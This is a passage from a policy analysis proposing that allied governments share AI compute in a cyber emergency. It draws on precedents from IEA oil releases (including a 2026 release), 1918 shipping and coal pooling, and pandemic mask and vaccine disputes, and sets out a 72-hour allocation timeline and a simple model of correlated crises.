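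Governments have never used the formula, although Sweden and others have asked for it. Oil & Gas Journal's *Iea's Weakening System* argues that losses might never reach the 7 percent trigger, because buyers who lose one source compete for oil from others, which spreads the loss through the market as a higher price. The article also suggests that the agency hesitates to act because members might refuse to share in a crisis.

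Domestic law was another weak point. The audit office of the US Congress, GAO (1985), warned that effective US participation depended on extending powers that were due to expire that June. A compute agreement that relied on Title I of the Defense Production Act would have the same problem.

### Oil stock releases, including 2026

The IEA has relied instead on coordinated stock releases, in which members put oil from their own reserves on the market at about the same time. The aim is to reduce the economic damage by adding oil to the global market, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. No member has to send a cargo to a particular ally. The agency coordinated such releases in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022, according to The Whistler's *IEA To Release 400 Million Barrels Of Oil Amid Middle East Crisis*.

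The sixth release followed the outbreak of the Iran war on February 28, 2026, which nearly stopped oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz. Eleven days later, on March 11, all 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels. MarineLink's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions* (2026) reported that the United States promised 172 million barrels, to be delivered over 120 days, or about 1.4 million barrels a day. Japan said it would act before the IEA's formal approval. Its prime minister planned to start drawing on national reserves as early as the following week, according to The Nation Thailand's *IEA approves record 400 million-barrel oil release after Iran war disrupts supply* (2026).

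The agreement was quick by diplomatic standards, but the oil moved slowly. On October 7, almost seven months later, 100 million barrels were still to come, according to *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026). *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* (Schuler, 2026) reports that members agreed that day to speed up deliveries, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel.

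The reserves were also small compared with the loss. MarineLink estimated that the whole release equaled about 20 days of the supply lost through the strait. Oil prices rose by nearly 5 percent on the day of the announcement as attacks on ships continued. The American reserve held 415 million barrels and was only 58 percent full, partly because damage to the underground storage caverns had slowed refilling, according to KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil* (2026).

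Allies can share compute much faster than oil, because the defenders only have to connect to the machines. But unlike oil, compute cannot be stored, so any unused chip time is lost. A compute reserve therefore has to consist of idle chips or chips that customers have agreed to give up in an emergency.

### Masks and vaccines during the pandemic

On April 2, 2020, President Trump used the Defense Production Act to make the American company 3M put the government's orders for N95 respirators first. The administration also asked 3M to import more respirators from its foreign plants and stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. Global Trade Alert's *Request that 3M not export respirators manufactured in the United States* notes that the export stop was a request, not a legally enforceable order.

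3M (2020) objected the next day, warning that health workers abroad depended on its respirators and that other countries would probably retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer respirators than before. The two sides settled on April 6. 3M (2020) announced that it would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its plant in China, and keep exporting to Canada and Latin America. That was 55.5 million imported respirators a month, compared with the 35 million a month 3M made in the United States.

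The threat of retaliation was credible because so many respirators came from abroad. A similar threat would be weaker for compute, because US companies run most of their compute at home, so an ally that lost access to machines in Virginia would have little to withhold in return.

The government soon restricted exports by law anyway. From April 7 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power in Title I of the DPA to hold shipments of certain masks and gloves at the border while it decided whether Americans needed them. It later exempted shipments to Canada and Mexico, among others. In a compute shortage, officials might use the same power to keep allies' work off American machines.

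Australia lost a vaccine shipment the following year. In late January 2021 the EU began requiring export permits for Covid-19 vaccines, after AstraZeneca cut its planned deliveries to Europe. The company applied to send about 250,000 doses to Australia from a plant near Rome. Australia had a contract with the company, but Italy refused the permit because its own people were short of vaccine and Australia had few cases. The European Commission did not object, and the decision became public on March 4.

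Later that year, during a large outbreak, Australia made a better arrangement with Britain. On September 3 it agreed to borrow 4 million Pfizer doses and return the same number before the end of the year. The first doses arrived within days. Britain had already bought the doses, regulators in both countries had approved the vaccine, and most British adults no longer needed it urgently.

### What an agreement has to settle in advance

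These efforts moved at very different speeds:

| Case | Start of the crisis | Agreement | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied shipping | February 1917 | November 1917 | Council began work in March 1918 |
| Coal for Italy | February 1918 | The same month | Target met in the first full month |
| Oil stocks | February 28, 2026 | March 11, 2026 | A quarter still to come on October 7 |
| 3M respirators | Early 2020 | April 6, 2020 | Over three months |
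| British vaccines for Australia | June 2021 | September 3, 2021 | First doses within days |

None of these earlier efforts would have met a 72-hour deadline counted from the start of the crisis. Delivery was quickest where governments already controlled the goods and had little left to negotiate. For compute, governments would need to settle at least five things beforehand: the trigger, each country's share, who assigns the machines, payment, and protection for companies.

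The oil treaty's numerical trigger would be hard to copy, because a cyberattack may greatly increase the need for chips without disabling any. A declaration by a named official would be a more practical trigger. The treaty's rule that help starts unless someone objects would still be useful if governments had four hours to object instead of several days.

Each host government's share should be stated as a number of chips, with a ceiling, so that nobody can repeat the empty promise to Belgium. That number could be set as a percentage of each site's capacity, as in a license condition. The host would also need a right to withdraw if it were itself attacked.

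Officials who can give orders in their own countries should assign the work, as they did in 1918. A duty officer in each government and a small joint desk would probably be enough. Australia already has a standing committee for sharing oil, as its IEA membership requires. Someone must also decide when the emergency ends. For oil releases, the IEA's governing board does this, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI).

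Payment is simpler if the government using the machines pays the normal rental price. That government could also owe the lender machine time, as Australia owed Britain vaccines.

Companies will want legal protection before they remove customers. In March 2020 Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits over industrial respirators used in hospitals, which reduced 3M's legal risk in selling them to hospitals. American law also gives oil companies a defense against certain antitrust and contract claims when they carry out approved IEA plans. Neither law would bind an Irish court, so the US government would have to promise to pay any damages a cloud company owed there.

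### The three sites over 72 hours

Suppose that, a year before the attack in the invented example, Ireland, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the companies at the three sites had agreed to supply the US government with the 100,000 H100-equivalents. Dublin would provide 40,000, Norway 40,000 and Abu Dhabi 20,000. Any host could withdraw if it was under attack, and the others would then provide up to 60,000 each.

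In this case the attack has also reached Emirati banks. The times in the table are guesses about a well-rehearsed operation.

| Hours | What happens | What needs prior agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | An American duty officer declares the emergency and contacts the three governments | The trigger, and who can answer at night |
| 1–5 | Companies report how many chips they can free without cutting off hospitals or banks | Labels for protected customers, and antitrust clearance |
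| 5–8 | The Emirates withdraw, and the joint desk moves their share to Norway | Shares, ceilings and the right to withdraw |
| 8–12 | Ireland and Norway confirm, and the companies receive their instructions | Consent in principle, price, and cover for legal claims |
| 12–24 | Customers save their work and move what they can | A clause in customer contracts that allows interruption |
| 24–30 | Engineers clear and wipe the machines | Nothing new |
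| 30–42 | Defenders load the AI model and their tools | Tested software for each type of chip, and approval to send the model abroad |
| 42–54 | Defenders try the system on 5,000 chips and fix faults | Nothing new |
| 54–66 | They expand to all 100,000 chips | Nothing new |
| 66–72 | Time in reserve | Nothing new |

The Norwegian site could be ready earlier because its tenant can stop its own jobs without waiting for hundreds of other customers. The lease may not allow the government's work, so the operator would have to approve it in advance.

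The schedule leaves only six hours to spare, and nearly all the negotiating is finished before it starts. If Norway needed five days to decide instead of a few hours, its 60,000 chips would be unavailable for most of that time. The defenders would lose 1.44 million H100-equivalent-hours each day, or 6 percent of the 24 million they want. Dublin could make up part of the loss by supplying its maximum.

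A twelve-hour rehearsal on 1,000 chips would cost $24,000 at the same hourly price, compared with $48 million for the ten days. It could reveal an expired password or a program that doesn't work on the local chips. IEA members rehearsed their oil-sharing system in simulated emergencies even though they never used it in a real one.

### When several allies need compute at once

The main objection to pooling is that allies may all need their machines at the same time. Suppose two allies each have 100 units of compute. Each normally needs 60, but needs 120 in a crisis.

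If only one ally is hit, it is 20 units short and the other has 40 to spare, so a loan covers the whole shortfall. If both are hit, each is 20 short and neither has anything to lend. Let *c* be the chance that the second ally is hit, given that the first one is. The cover that the first ally can expect from the agreement is then

20 × (1 − *c*)

The expected cover is 18 units if *c* is 10 percent, but only 4 if *c* is 80 percent. Each ally could instead keep 20 extra units of its own, which would work whatever *c* is. But if a unit is 1,000 H100s, keeping 20 units idle all year would cost each ally about $350 million at the assumed rental price.

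An AI or cyber crisis could have a high *c*, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in shared software or network equipment in many countries on the same day. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Two allies might also be using the same AI supplier when its models fail or misbehave.

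Some attacks do stay within one country. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and news websites with traffic for about three weeks during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. In a case like that, *c* would be low, and Estonia could have borrowed capacity from almost any ally. Attacks can also reach allies at different times. If an attack reaches Norway a week after the United States, Norway can lend machines for that week, provided it can get them back quickly.

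Normal use is also fixed in the model, which is too pessimistic. If each ally postponed a third of its normal work, it would need 40 units for the rest and 60 for the crisis, and neither would be short. Much AI training can wait ten days, although its owners would want compensation. Under the oil formula, countries likewise cut consumption before anyone has to share.

In 1918 the Allies were all short of ships but still gained from cooperating. Salter describes how Italian passenger liners were carrying food, which they did badly, while Britain and the United States were carrying American troops in less suitable ships. The countries swapped tasks, and both food and troops moved more efficiently. Two allies could do the same with compute if one had chips better suited to running the AI model and the other could take over some of the first ally's ordinary work.

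A stronger reply to the objection is that a patch can protect every country that uses the software. In the model, each ally in crisis has 60 units of extra work. Suppose *s* of those units go to finding and fixing flaws in software that both allies use. If both are hit and they do that part only once, their combined need falls from 240 to 240 − *s*. Their combined capacity is 200, so they avoid a shortage if *s* is at least 40, which is two-thirds of each ally's extra work.

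Dividing the work helps most when lending helps least:

| Chance that the second ally is also hit | Expected shortage removed by lending alone | By lending, plus 20 units of shared work | By lending, plus 40 units of shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 40 |

A single discovery can protect computers in many places. A British researcher stopped most copies of the WannaCry malware from spreading, wherever they were, by registering an internet address he had found in its code. This took hardly any computing power. Finding hundreds of unknown flaws would take much more, but each fix could then be copied with almost no effort.

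Governments may still disagree about which programs to examine first. The United States might choose software for its power grid, while Norway might choose a hospital system that few Americans use. The allies could agree to start with widely used operating systems and leave each government some machines for its own priorities.

Trust would be harder to establish. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret to use them for spying, and one ally might suspect another of withholding the most valuable ones. Allies would also have to release fixes together, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. If American hospitals got a patch on Monday and Irish hospitals on Thursday, the Irish hospitals could be in more danger during those three days than before the patch existed.
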